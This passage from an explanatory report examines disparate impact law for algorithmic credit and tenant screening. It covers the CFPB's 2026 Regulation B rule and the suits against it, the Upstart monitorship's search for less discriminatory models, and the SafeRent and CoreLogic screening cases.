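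The CFPB also worries that the threat of disparate impact claims leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which ECOA is supposed to prevent, and deters them from trying new or cheaper methods. Black and colleagues documented that many lenders kept race data away from their modelers for fear of disparate treatment claims, which counts against the first worry. An industry commenter argued for doing without the liability because lenders already want to find any unnecessary policy that stops them from making good loans. That incentive is real, but the lawyer who said the bank would not otherwise do its reviews evidently did not think it was enough.

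Industry commenters were more worried about testing than this suggests. A few asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, so they were probably not sure such tests were safe. They noted that state law and the FHA would still require lenders to consider the effects of their policies, and that some lenders wanted the information for business reasons.

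### How the rule changes the value of a test

The amended commentary on Regulation B still bars a lender from using a neutral-looking input as a proxy if the lender designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor a group. Lenders therefore still have a reason to review their inputs, but the CFPB's rule gives them no reason to compare approval rates. The rule's effect on measurement thus resembles that of HUD's 2019 proposal.

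When liability depends on intent, it is also riskier for a lender to know what causes a disparity. Suppose a car lender's test shows that one input adds almost nothing to accuracy and accounts for much of the gap in approvals. If the lender keeps the input, a plaintiff could use the test as evidence that it meant to exclude people. The test would not prove intent by itself, but a lender that never ran it would not face this risk.

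Fixing a disparity could also create legal risk. The CFPB has said that trying to avoid disparate impact can push lenders into disparate treatment, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that this signals to lenders that the analysis itself is illegal. The complaint probably overstates the CFPB's position, since measuring a disparity does not treat any applicant differently. But a cautious lawyer might now advise against testing because the lender could get into trouble for ignoring the result or for acting on it.

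### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed the first suit against the rule on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington, DC. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit that negotiates lending commitments with banks, and two companies that sell fair lending analysis, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA, failed to justify its change of position and allowed only 32 days for comments. They also claim that Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, had no lawful authority to issue rules. If the judge strikes down the rule because Vought lacked authority or because the CFPB justified it poorly, the meaning of ECOA could remain unsettled.

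The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it has been in force since July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule for written arguments that runs until January 12, 2027. The article predicts that the losing side will appeal and suggests that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

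The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It challenges the same three parts of the rule, which cover disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs.

Before either court reaches the merits, the plaintiffs must show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a nonprofit must prove that the rule directly interfered with its core activities, which is usually harder than proving a financial loss. It adds that a court dismissed an NFHA case against HUD in 2018 because the group could not prove this. The two companies in the Washington case can point to lost business, so their claims about how much less testing lenders are buying affect whether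 the case can proceed.

### The laws that still apply

Mortgage lenders have the most reason to keep testing, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans and anyone can check the public mortgage data for disparities. A lender that makes both mortgages and car loans might keep one testing program for both, since it has already paid for the staff and software.

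For other loans, courts decide whether ECOA permits disparate impact claims, and the CFPB's rule does not bind them. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that the act permits these claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Plaintiffs have five years to sue under the act, so a model that refuses applicants in 2026 could still lead to a lawsuit in 2031, when the CFPB may have changed its rule again.

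ECOA's safe harbor could also reduce this threat. A lender isn't liable for an act done in good faith and in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A car lender could argue that this protects any decision made while the amended Regulation B was in force. A plaintiff could reply that the rule doesn't tell lenders to use any particular model, so a lender can't conform to it by using one with a needless disparity. No court seems likely to settle this soon. If the lenders' argument succeeds, they will have a complete defense without running any tests.

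State law fills part of the gap, including for student loans, which the FHA does not cover. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's scoring model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Like the ZIP code model in the previous discussion of accuracy, the college variable penalizes reliable borrowers for the defaults of others.

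The state also faulted Earnest for failing to test its models for disparate impact, and the company agreed to set up a program of fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments. This kind of enforcement gives lenders a stronger incentive to test than the ordinary threat of a lawsuit does. In the first section's calculation, a lender that does not test saves the cost of the test and faces the same liability L. If a state treats the missing test as a failing in itself, L is higher for lenders that do not test.

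States can't easily replace federal examiners, though. *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) began when New York's attorney general asked national banks about racial disparities in their mortgage prices. The Supreme Court held that a state may sue a national bank to enforce the state's fair lending law but may not inspect the bank's records on its own authority, so a state generally has to go to court before it can see a national bank's tests. That leaves the largest banks facing lawsuits, which participants in the interview study worried about less than examinations.

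### Have lenders cut back?

No one appears to have independently measured whether lenders test less than they did before 2025. The most direct evidence comes from the complaint filed by the two companies suing the CFPB, BLDS and SolasAI. Both report that clients have reduced spending on their services. SolasAI, which licenses software that looks for disparities and suggests alternative models, adds that some prospective clients paused contract talks in anticipation of the rule and that it delayed raising capital for its disparate impact product.

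The companies make specific claims and are in a good position to know. But they need to show harm to stay in court, they give no figures, and a client that spends less on a vendor may have moved the work to its own staff. They also made these statements in May 2026, two months before the rule took effect, so the statements mostly show how lenders reacted to the prospect of the rule and to the earlier retreat by examiners.

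Predictions of how the rule will affect lenders' testing differ. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks' fair lending programs would hardly change, since states and private parties could still bring disparate impact claims. NFHA expects less demand for its help with testing because the rule removes lenders' main incentive to test, although it also argues in its complaint that lenders will struggle to reconcile the rule with the FHA and state laws that still impose disparate impact liability. Both could be right about different lenders. A large mortgage bank has a fair lending department, its loan data are public, and it is subject to the FHA, while a company that makes only personal loans in states with weak fair lending laws has lost most of its legal reasons to test.

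A bank could also keep its department but have it do less. It might stop searching for alternative models but still review inputs, or run the same tests and accept larger gaps. Vendors' sales would not fully reflect such a change, and outsiders would probably not see it because bank examination findings are confidential.

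## Upstart and the search for less discriminatory lending models

Black and colleagues heard in their 2026 interviews that regulators never told banks how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. The most detailed public attempt to answer that question comes from Upstart, an online lending company that let an outside monitor test its model between 2020 and 2024. Upstart and the monitor agreed on nearly everything except how much accuracy to give up.

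### Why many models are about equally good

Equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose the example lender's current model wrongly refuses 100 people who would have repaid, 30 of them white and 70 Black. Another model also wrongly refuses 100, but 50 from each group, and otherwise approves the same number of people in each group. It approves 580 white applicants and 440 Black applicants, which raises the adverse impact ratio (AIR) from 0.70 to 0.76. On net, 20 fewer white applicants who would have repaid get loans, and 20 more Black applicants who would have repaid get them.

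Alternatives like this are common because training involves many arbitrary choices, including the inputs, the settings and the random order of the data. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million small models on public income, employment and mortgage data, changing only the random parts of the process. The gap in selection rates between white people and others often varied by about 20 points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five. The researchers used samples of 3,000 records and expect less variation in the much larger datasets that lenders use.

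A lender that looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest of these models by luck. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that deliberately searching a set of near-equal models produced much smaller disparities than picking one arbitrarily. Their set included every possible pattern of approvals, even those that no ordinary training method would produce, so a real lender should expect to gain less.

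### How a search works

To search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a lender trains many candidate models, varying the inputs, the settings or the random seed, which fixes the random steps in training. It then uses data kept out of training to calculate each candidate's AIR and a measure of accuracy such as the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The lender decides how much accuracy it will give up, discards the candidates that lose more than that, and picks the one with the highest AIR from the rest.

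Suppose the example lender ends up with these candidates:

| Model | White approvals (of 1,000) | Black approvals (of 1,000) | AIR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| New random seed | 600 | 432 | 0.72 | 0.725 |
| New inputs and settings | 590 | 480 | 0.81 | 0.720 |
| Half the inputs removed | 580 | 520 | 0.90 | 0.709 |

With a tolerance of 1 percent, the AUC can fall as low as 0.725 × 0.99 = 0.718. The model with new inputs and settings scores 0.720, a loss of 0.7 percent, so it counts as an LDA and the lender picks it. With a tolerance of zero it does not count, although it would approve 60 more Black applicants and misorder only five more pairs in every thousand. The lender could then use only the new random seed, which raises the AIR to just 0.72. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the minimum AUC would be 0.705, and the lender could remove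 half the inputs and reach an AIR of 0.90.

Lenders' tolerances vary, but *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer protection law, lists three that recur in practice. Some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model, some accept one within the current model's margin of statistical error, and some accept anything more accurate than the model they used before the current one. Under the last standard, the example lender could remove half the inputs if its previous model had an AUC of 0.70.

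The number of models to choose from grows quickly as the tolerance increases, and Dai and colleagues advise companies to set the largest tolerance their business can bear. They also found that, with enough data, the average model in the set loses about as much as the tolerance allows. A lender that accepts a 1 percent loss should therefore expect to lose about 1 percent.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

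Upstart runs a platform that banks and investors use to approve and price consumer loans. Its machine learning model considers borrowers' education as well as ordinary credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. Several Democratic senators wrote to the company, and the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund began talks with it.

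In December 2020 the three parties appointed Relman Colfax, a law firm, as a neutral monitor. The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, required the firm to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. It did not define "maintain," and the later dispute was largely about that word's meaning. The firm worked with the analytics company Sentrana and with BLDS, which is now one of the plaintiffs suing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

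Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one minority group had the same average as the others.

### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, describes most of the testing. The monitor found no single input that was likely to act as a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. It could not check whether the model combined inputs to form such a proxy.

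The monitor then compared outcomes, using estimates of applicants' race. It considered a gap in approvals serious if the gap was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio (AIR) was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual four-fifths. The AIR for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in early 2021, the third quarter of 2021 and early 2022, while no other group tested fell below that threshold. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so outsiders can't tell whether the AIR was closer to 0.89 or 0.60.

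The monitor searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and retuning the model's settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, which covers defaults and early repayment. It also required that an alternative create no new serious disparity for another group.

Most of the candidates lost too much accuracy or did not improve the AIR. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

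| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have increased its immediate revenue. Its partners would have borne the expected losses, and Upstart feared they would take their money elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment correctly, but the monitor found signs that it overpredicted default, so the true cost may have been lower.

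### How much accuracy is too much to lose

The monitor based its tolerance on the uncertainty in Upstart's own accuracy figure. Upstart had divided its data into five parts, trained its model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. The error score varied from part to part, and the monitor calculated that the average was uncertain by about 10 points either way, with 68 percent probability. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative should be good enough if its average fell within the same range, as Model 2's did and Model 4's did not.

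Upstart compared the two models directly on the same data and tested whether the alternative was reliably worse. Suppose the example lender tests its current model on five batches of loans and gets AUCs of 0.700, 0.710, 0.725, 0.740 and 0.750. The average is 0.725, and the monitor's method would give a range of about 0.716 to 0.734. The alternative scores 0.005 lower on every batch, for an average of 0.720. That is within the range, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But because it scores lower on all five batches, Upstart's method would leave little doubt that it is less accurate.

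Upstart had the better method for deciding which model was more accurate. The monitor replied, reasonably, that a difference can be certain and still too small to matter. But the monitor's range doesn't measure whether a difference matters either, because it shrinks as a lender tests on more data. The monitor calculated that with Upstart's 15 test results instead of five, the range would have been closer to 5 points than 10. Model 2 would then have qualified by only 0.2 points, though its effect on the business would have been the same.

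A tolerance stated in money would avoid this problem. The estimated 3.6 percent loss of profit is more relevant than Model 2's position in the range to whether the model would serve the business, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might count that loss against it. Upstart's practice also suggests a minimum tolerance. Because updating has costs, Upstart usually replaced a model only if the new one improved the error score by at least one point, so it would find it hard to argue that a loss of less than one point is unacceptable.

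The monitor also tested whether small losses of accuracy last. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one with all of Upstart's inputs and one with inputs chosen to reduce the disparity. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse and beat the other model on two of five batches. The result supports the monitor only weakly, because the test covered one quarter and used a simplified model, and the monitor had chosen the inputs using data that included the 2019 loans.

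The law did not settle the question, and the monitor knew of no court decision on comparable facts. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while others require only that it serve the defendant's legitimate needs. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the credit rule, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from that rule, so a consumer lender now has less reason to resolve the question.

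### How the monitorship ended

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished its analysis, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same methods to later versions. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold, agreed to search for alternatives whenever a significant disparity fell below it, and tested for disparities before each update. Upstart rejected the monitor's tolerance, and the parties could not agree on another.

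The monitor warned that if an alternative has to match the current model's accuracy exactly, even an elaborate testing program "risks simply becoming window-dressing". Developers optimize the current model for the chosen accuracy score, so a fairer model will usually do slightly worse on it, which is a strong argument against a tolerance of zero. In the example lender's table, zero tolerance added only 12 approvals of Black applicants. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not check this.

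Upstart had also developed a stronger search technique called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks for disparities and feeds corrections back into training. Citing operating costs, the company planned to use it to reduce disparities only when the AIR fell below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to use a more traditional search.

### A legal duty to search

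Upstart took part voluntarily, and most lenders would probably not open their models to lawyers chosen by a civil rights group. The monitor took most of two years to find an alternative, and by then Upstart had changed its model. Black and colleagues use the case to support the legal duty to search for less discriminatory models that they proposed in 2024. They argue that Upstart would probably have found an alternative sooner and more cheaply if the law had required it to look.

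Under the proposal, a lender that defends its model as necessary at the second step of a disparate impact case would also have to show that it made a reasonable search for LDAs before launch. A plaintiff could still win at the third step by finding an alternative that the lender had missed. In the early 1970s, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and the 1978 hiring guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of justifying a test. HUD refused in 2013 to make defendants prove that no alternative existed, but the proposed duty is easier to meet because a lender would only have to show that it had searched reasonably.

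A company would need a process for each of four tasks, with records to show that it had followed them:

- collecting or estimating the demographic data it needs
- measuring disparities before launch and regularly afterward
- searching for alternatives, and explaining why it stopped when it did
- deciding whether to adopt an alternative

Courts would presume that a company without these processes had failed in its duty. Black and colleagues would expect companies to make any change that pays for itself, to follow methods that research has shown to work, and to spend more when the disparity is larger.

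This would change the first section's calculation, in which a lender with $0.9 million at stake saved money by not testing. If failing to search raised the lender's expected liability to $1.5 million, skipping the test would cost $0.45 million and testing would cost $0.4 million, so the lender would test.

The duty would not have resolved the Upstart dispute, however. Black and colleagues define an LDA as a model of equal accuracy, but they count models as equally accurate if the difference is below some threshold, such as the monitor's range. Upstart already had a search process but rejected the monitor's threshold, and a duty to search without an agreed threshold would leave a court to choose one.

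### What a search can find

Some objections concern what is mathematically possible. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examined the arguments a company might make in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* and found most of them weak.

A perfect model would have a disparity if groups repaid at different rates, but that does not show that a company's imperfect model needs one. Suppose 80 percent of the example lender's white applicants and 70 percent of its Black applicants would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates would differ by ten points. One measure of a model's usefulness is the share of reliable applicants it approves minus the share of unreliable ones. Equalizing the approval rates with the least loss of usefulness would mean refusing 100 of the 1,500 reliable applicants, which would lower the perfect model's score from 1 to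 0.93. A model with an AUC of 0.725 would score only about 0.33 at best, if its scores follow bell curves. A model with no disparity could therefore be just as useful as that one, although the lender may not be able to find it with the data it has.

Laufer and colleagues proved that searching for a less discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But they also found an efficient way to get as close as desired to the best answer, assuming the company knows the true risk of each type of applicant. A company can therefore cite computational difficulty as an excuse for missing the very best model, but not for missing a much better one.

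The more serious problem is that improvements can disappear on new data. Laufer and colleagues retrained models at random and picked the one with the smallest disparity out of 100. On a large income dataset, the chosen model's gap in selection rates on new data was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average model's. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial disparity was tiny, they found no reliable improvement. Even the largest of these gains is less than the seven points by which the example lender's alternative narrows its gap, so the lender would probably have to change its model's inputs or settings, not just retrain it.

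Picking the best of many candidates also exaggerates the gain. Suppose 100 models all have a true AIR of 0.70, and chance moves each measured ratio by about 0.02. The highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.75, although that model is no better than the others. To detect this, a lender needs to test the model on data that played no part in the choice.

Plaintiffs face a worse version of the same problem. With the lender's records, an expert could build a model that memorizes who repaid and approves everyone else at equal rates. The model would look perfect in court but be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether a proposed model is reasonably likely to perform well in the future, and to judge past conduct by the data available when the company built its model.

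They also object to punishing companies for the models they rejected. On the income data, the candidate with the smallest disparity in testing was also the best on new data in only 30 to 73 percent of trials, so an honest search will often reject a model that later looks fairer. Under Black and colleagues' proposal, a rejected model could serve as evidence that the lender knew of a better one. That is reasonable if the lender's own tests showed the rejected model was better when it made the choice. If courts used later data, a lender that tried 100 models could have 99 of them used as evidence against it, so trying only two would be safer.

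The AIR is an incomplete target because a lender could raise it by approving Black applicants almost at random, which would give loans to people who can't repay and still refuse many who can. In *Modernizing Fair Lending* (2024), Caro, Gillis and Nelson criticize fair lending practice for focusing on gaps in approvals and interest rates and overlooking whether a model predicts equally well for each group. Relman Colfax required that an alternative model not be meaningfully less accurate for any group, but it acknowledged in 2024 that it had not checked whether Model 2 met this condition.

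### When a lender can stop

Industry critics complain that nobody has set a limit on the search, which could continue indefinitely since one more model might always be fairer. The computing is often cheap. Hays and colleagues estimated that their 4 million models cost about $165 to train. But lenders' models are larger, and a lender also has to pay staff to validate and document any model it might use.

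Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping. A lender trains models one at a time and keeps the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. After each, it calculates the most it could expect to gain from another, and it stops when that gain is worth less than the cost. If u is the smallest gap so far, t the number of models trained and δ the accepted risk of being wrong, the expected gain is at most

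u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))].

The expression in brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. Suppose the example lender has trained 100 models, the smallest gap is 11 points (59 percent against 48 percent), and δ is 5 percent. The chance is at most 7.4 percent, so one more model should narrow the gap by no more than 0.8 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit on the average gain is about 0.1 points. The rule is cautious because it assumes that any better model might remove the gap completely. In the paper's experiments, the real gains fell to hundredths of a point after about 60 models.

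The lender could show the calculation to a court or an examiner as evidence that it had searched enough. But the calculation applies only to repeated training with a fixed method. A lender could choose a method whose models barely differ, train hundreds of them and prove that training more would be pointless, without trying different inputs. Hays and colleagues say that the rule covers only one part of a search, and a regulator that accepted it would also have to ask how the lender chose the method.

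### Whether the search is itself discrimination

In the example lender's table, the model with new inputs and settings approves ten fewer white applicants than the current one. A white applicant whom only the new model rejects could claim disparate treatment, arguing that the lender chose that model because of race. Opponents of LDA searches can also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions.

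Black and colleagues reply that the decision rested on the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not apply directly to private companies. It also concerned colleges that considered race when deciding on individual applicants. A lender comparing models considers race only in the overall results, and the model it picks treats applicants with identical files the same way.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is a harder case for them. The Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored well. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, but said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races before they give it. A lender that compares candidate models before launch is in a better position than one that replaces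 a model after applicants have received their decisions. This is another reason to search early, although *Ricci* was an employment case and courts might not apply it to credit in the same way.

The legal risk grows as lenders use race more directly in building a model. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that the lender's risk estimates were inaccurate for some groups and that its loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than those to others. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the estimates but violated fair lending law. Training a model to equalize approval rates uses race less directly than adding it as an input but more directly than comparing finished models, and Black and colleagues concede that it may raise legal concerns. Upstart's adversarial debiasing uses information about disparities during training,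 so it is more exposed to legal challenge than a search that only compares finished models.

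## Tenant screening: who tests a model that a landlord buys

Upstart could test its lending model because it had built the model, saw every application and learned who repaid. In rental housing, the tenant screening company and the landlord usually each have only part of this information. The landlord buys a report on each applicant, then decides whether to rent. If the reports lead the landlord to refuse more Black applicants, each company can blame the other, and neither has everything it needs to measure and fix the disparity.

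### What the landlord buys

The landlord enters an applicant's details into the vendor's software, which matches them against credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. Some vendors return only a list of records. Others return a score, a pass or fail, or a recommendation to accept the applicant, refuse them, or accept them with a condition such as an extra fee. HUD (2024) wrote in its guidance on tenant screening that hundreds of companies offer this service and together earn about $1 billion a year.

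The landlord or the vendor may set the standard an applicant has to meet, but the vendor chooses the defaults and how far the landlord can change them. The standard alone can produce a large racial disparity. HUD cited figures showing that more than half of white households had credit scores above 700, against 21 percent of Black households. If a landlord's applicants resembled those households, requiring a score above 700 would produce an adverse impact ratio (AIR) below 0.42.

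HUD also knew of no study showing that credit scores predict a successful tenancy. Its figures were for FICO scores, which were designed to predict loan default, and many households in financial trouble pay rent before other debts. A landlord that defends a credit cutoff as necessary therefore needs evidence that may not exist.

The records can also be wrong. Some vendors don't update the court data they buy, so a report may omit a later dismissal. Software that matches records on names alone can assign one person's record to another, and HUD noted that this happens more often with surnames common among Hispanic, Asian and Black people.

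The two companies would usually have the following information about a score that the vendor designed:

| | Landlord | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| How the score weighs each record | Usually not | Yes |
| The minimum score | Yes | Yes, if its software applies it |
| Who applied | Its own applicants | Every customer's applicants |
| Who got an apartment | Yes | Only if landlords report it |
| Who paid the rent | Its own tenants | Only if landlords report it |
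| Applicants' race | Rarely, but it can estimate | Rarely, but it can estimate |

A landlord can calculate its adverse impact ratio (AIR) from its own decisions and estimates of applicants' race, but a small landlord would learn little from the result. If the true approval rates were 60 percent for white applicants and 42 percent for Black applicants, a landlord would need about 120 applicants from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the 5 percent significance level. At 30 a year from each group, collecting that many would take four years. The vendor could pool thousands of applicants and quickly count how many in each group fall below a given cutoff. It would have more trouble showing that the score predicts who pays rent, or that a fairer score would predict this equally well, because the landlords have the payment records.

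### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. Fortune (2024) reports that she received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. Louis, another applicant named Monica Douglas and a Somerville nonprofit sued SafeRent Solutions, which produced the screening score, and the company that managed the property.

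SafeRent's score drew on credit history and on debts unrelated to rent. SafeRent compared the score with the landlord's threshold to recommend declining an applicant or accepting with conditions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024). The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, says that landlords could not adjust the score and that it gave no weight to a voucher. Yet public housing authorities pay on average more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, whatever the tenant's credit history.

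The plaintiffs claimed that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers, and that it discriminated against voucher holders of any race, which Massachusetts law forbids. They needed an alternative, and a fairly obvious one was for landlords to ignore the credit-based score when a public agency was paying most of the rent.

SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords. The Justice Department filed a statement in January 2023 supporting the plaintiffs on this question. It argued that SafeRent could be liable because its algorithm still played a role in access to housing, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley agreed and let the Fair Housing Act (FHA) claim against SafeRent proceed. She decided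 only that a vendor could be liable if the allegations were true.

The parties settled, so the plaintiffs never had to prove their claims. SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million without admitting fault. Of this, $1.175 million went into a fund to pay class members and certain costs, according to Cohen Milstein (2024). The class covered voucher holders in Massachusetts who were denied housing because of their SafeRent scores, from May 2020 for Black and Hispanic applicants and from May 2021 for everyone else. Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024.

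SafeRent also accepted limits on its product for five years, and these apply nationwide:

- It has to leave out the score and any accept or decline recommendation based on it, unless the landlord certifies that the applicant has no voucher.
- It cannot show a score when a landlord uses its model for affordable housing.
- It can score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), or a similar organization that both sides accept, validates the score for them.
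- It has to train landlords on the differences between its three models.

In its *Final Approval Order* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts kept authority over the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes.

The validation term is stricter than the defense HUD proposed in 2019, which would have let a defendant pick its own validator. SafeRent needs a validator that the plaintiffs trust, and the validation has to cover the people whose treatment was in dispute. But the company can also comply by never scoring voucher holders, which leaves it nothing to test. That is probably a good result for applicants like Louis, but it has not produced public evidence of whether the score predicts who pays the rent, for them or for anyone else.

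### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (Greater Boston Legal Services, 2024), fought a longer case under its old name over a different product, CrimSAFE. CrimSAFE searches for criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions and reports those that meet the landlord's chosen criteria.

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the management company, WinnResidential, refused her request. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was withdrawn by April 2017. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, after Arroyo had filed a discrimination complaint with the state.

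The building's manager could not have explained the refusal, because WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to hide the details from on-site staff. The company had chosen this setting because executives worried that leasing commissions would influence staff decisions. In its answer to the state complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind such findings and cited its "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic maintained that the landlord made the decision.

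Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that denials based on criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. The judge let the case proceed in 2019 but ruled against them after a ten-day trial, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023). The judge reasoned that the FHA did not apply to CoreLogic because the company neither set the terms of a rental nor made housing unavailable. The landlord chose which records counted and whether to reject anyone. The ruling came six days before Kelley's decision in Massachusetts.

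The Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on appeal, asking the court in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* to throw out the ruling and send the case back. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit instead upheld the result on the race claims, for a different reason, in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The judges held that the FHA excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable, but a plaintiff has to prove that the company proximately caused the denial. Proximate cause requires a direct link, and it is not enough that the company could have foreseen the harm.

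The judges thought the link was too weak because the landlord, WinnResidential, made so many decisions after CoreLogic supplied the software. It chose which types of offense to screen for, how far back to look, who could see the full report, whether to investigate further, and whether to refuse the applicant. The report's default message also included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records".

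Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the problem by not offering old records or charges without convictions. The judges answered that federal law lets the company report charges less than seven years old, and that requiring it to restrict lawful information would extend liability too far. She also relied on employment cases in which a biased supervisor manipulates the person who makes the final decision. The judges rejected the comparison because the screening policy was WinnResidential's own.

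The court also held that the fair housing center had no standing, because spending money to investigate and oppose a product is not an injury. That left only Arroyo's claim, which concerned Hispanic applicants. The standing ruling could make such cases harder to find, since a nonprofit that hears from many rejected renters can notice a pattern that a single renter can't.

### What the two cases mean for a vendor

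The cases involved different products, which makes their results easier to reconcile. SafeRent allegedly fixed the weights in its score and told landlords whom to decline, while CoreLogic let landlords choose the criteria. A plaintiff in New York, Connecticut or Vermont, the states the appeals court covers, might still win against a vendor that sells a closed score with a recommendation. The vendor would argue that the landlord always makes the final decision, so the denial never follows directly from the score. The appeals court's opinion doesn't settle this question and doesn't bind judges in Massachusetts.

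A cautious vendor could respond to the CoreLogic ruling by offering more settings, dropping recommendations and reminding landlords to check every record. Some of these changes would help applicants, and HUD's guidance also favored customizable products. But none of them requires the vendor to measure anything, and more settings make the product harder to test. CrimSAFE lets a landlord look back 0 to 99 years for convictions and 0 to 7 years for charges. If the landlord can choose separately for felonies and lesser offenses, there are 100 × 100 × 8 × 8 = 640,000 combinations for a single type of crime. A vendor could still run past applications through the defaults and the most popular settings, but it has little reason to if the law treats the settings as the landlord's responsibility.

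### Landlord only, vendor only, or both

How liability is divided affects testing. Suppose a vendor sells one score to 200 landlords, and there is a 30 percent chance that the score has an unlawful disparity. If it does, rejected applicants can be expected to recover $4 million, or $20,000 per landlord. The vendor can test the score on everyone's applicants for $100,000 and repair it for $1 million. A landlord can test it only on its own applicants, for $10,000.

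If only landlords are liable, each faces an expected cost of 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000. A test costs more than that, so no landlord tests. The vendor loses nothing unless customers complain. Together the landlords expect to lose $1.2 million, although the vendor could test and repair the score for an expected $0.4 million. A national management company might have enough buildings to insist on a test, but most landlords would not.

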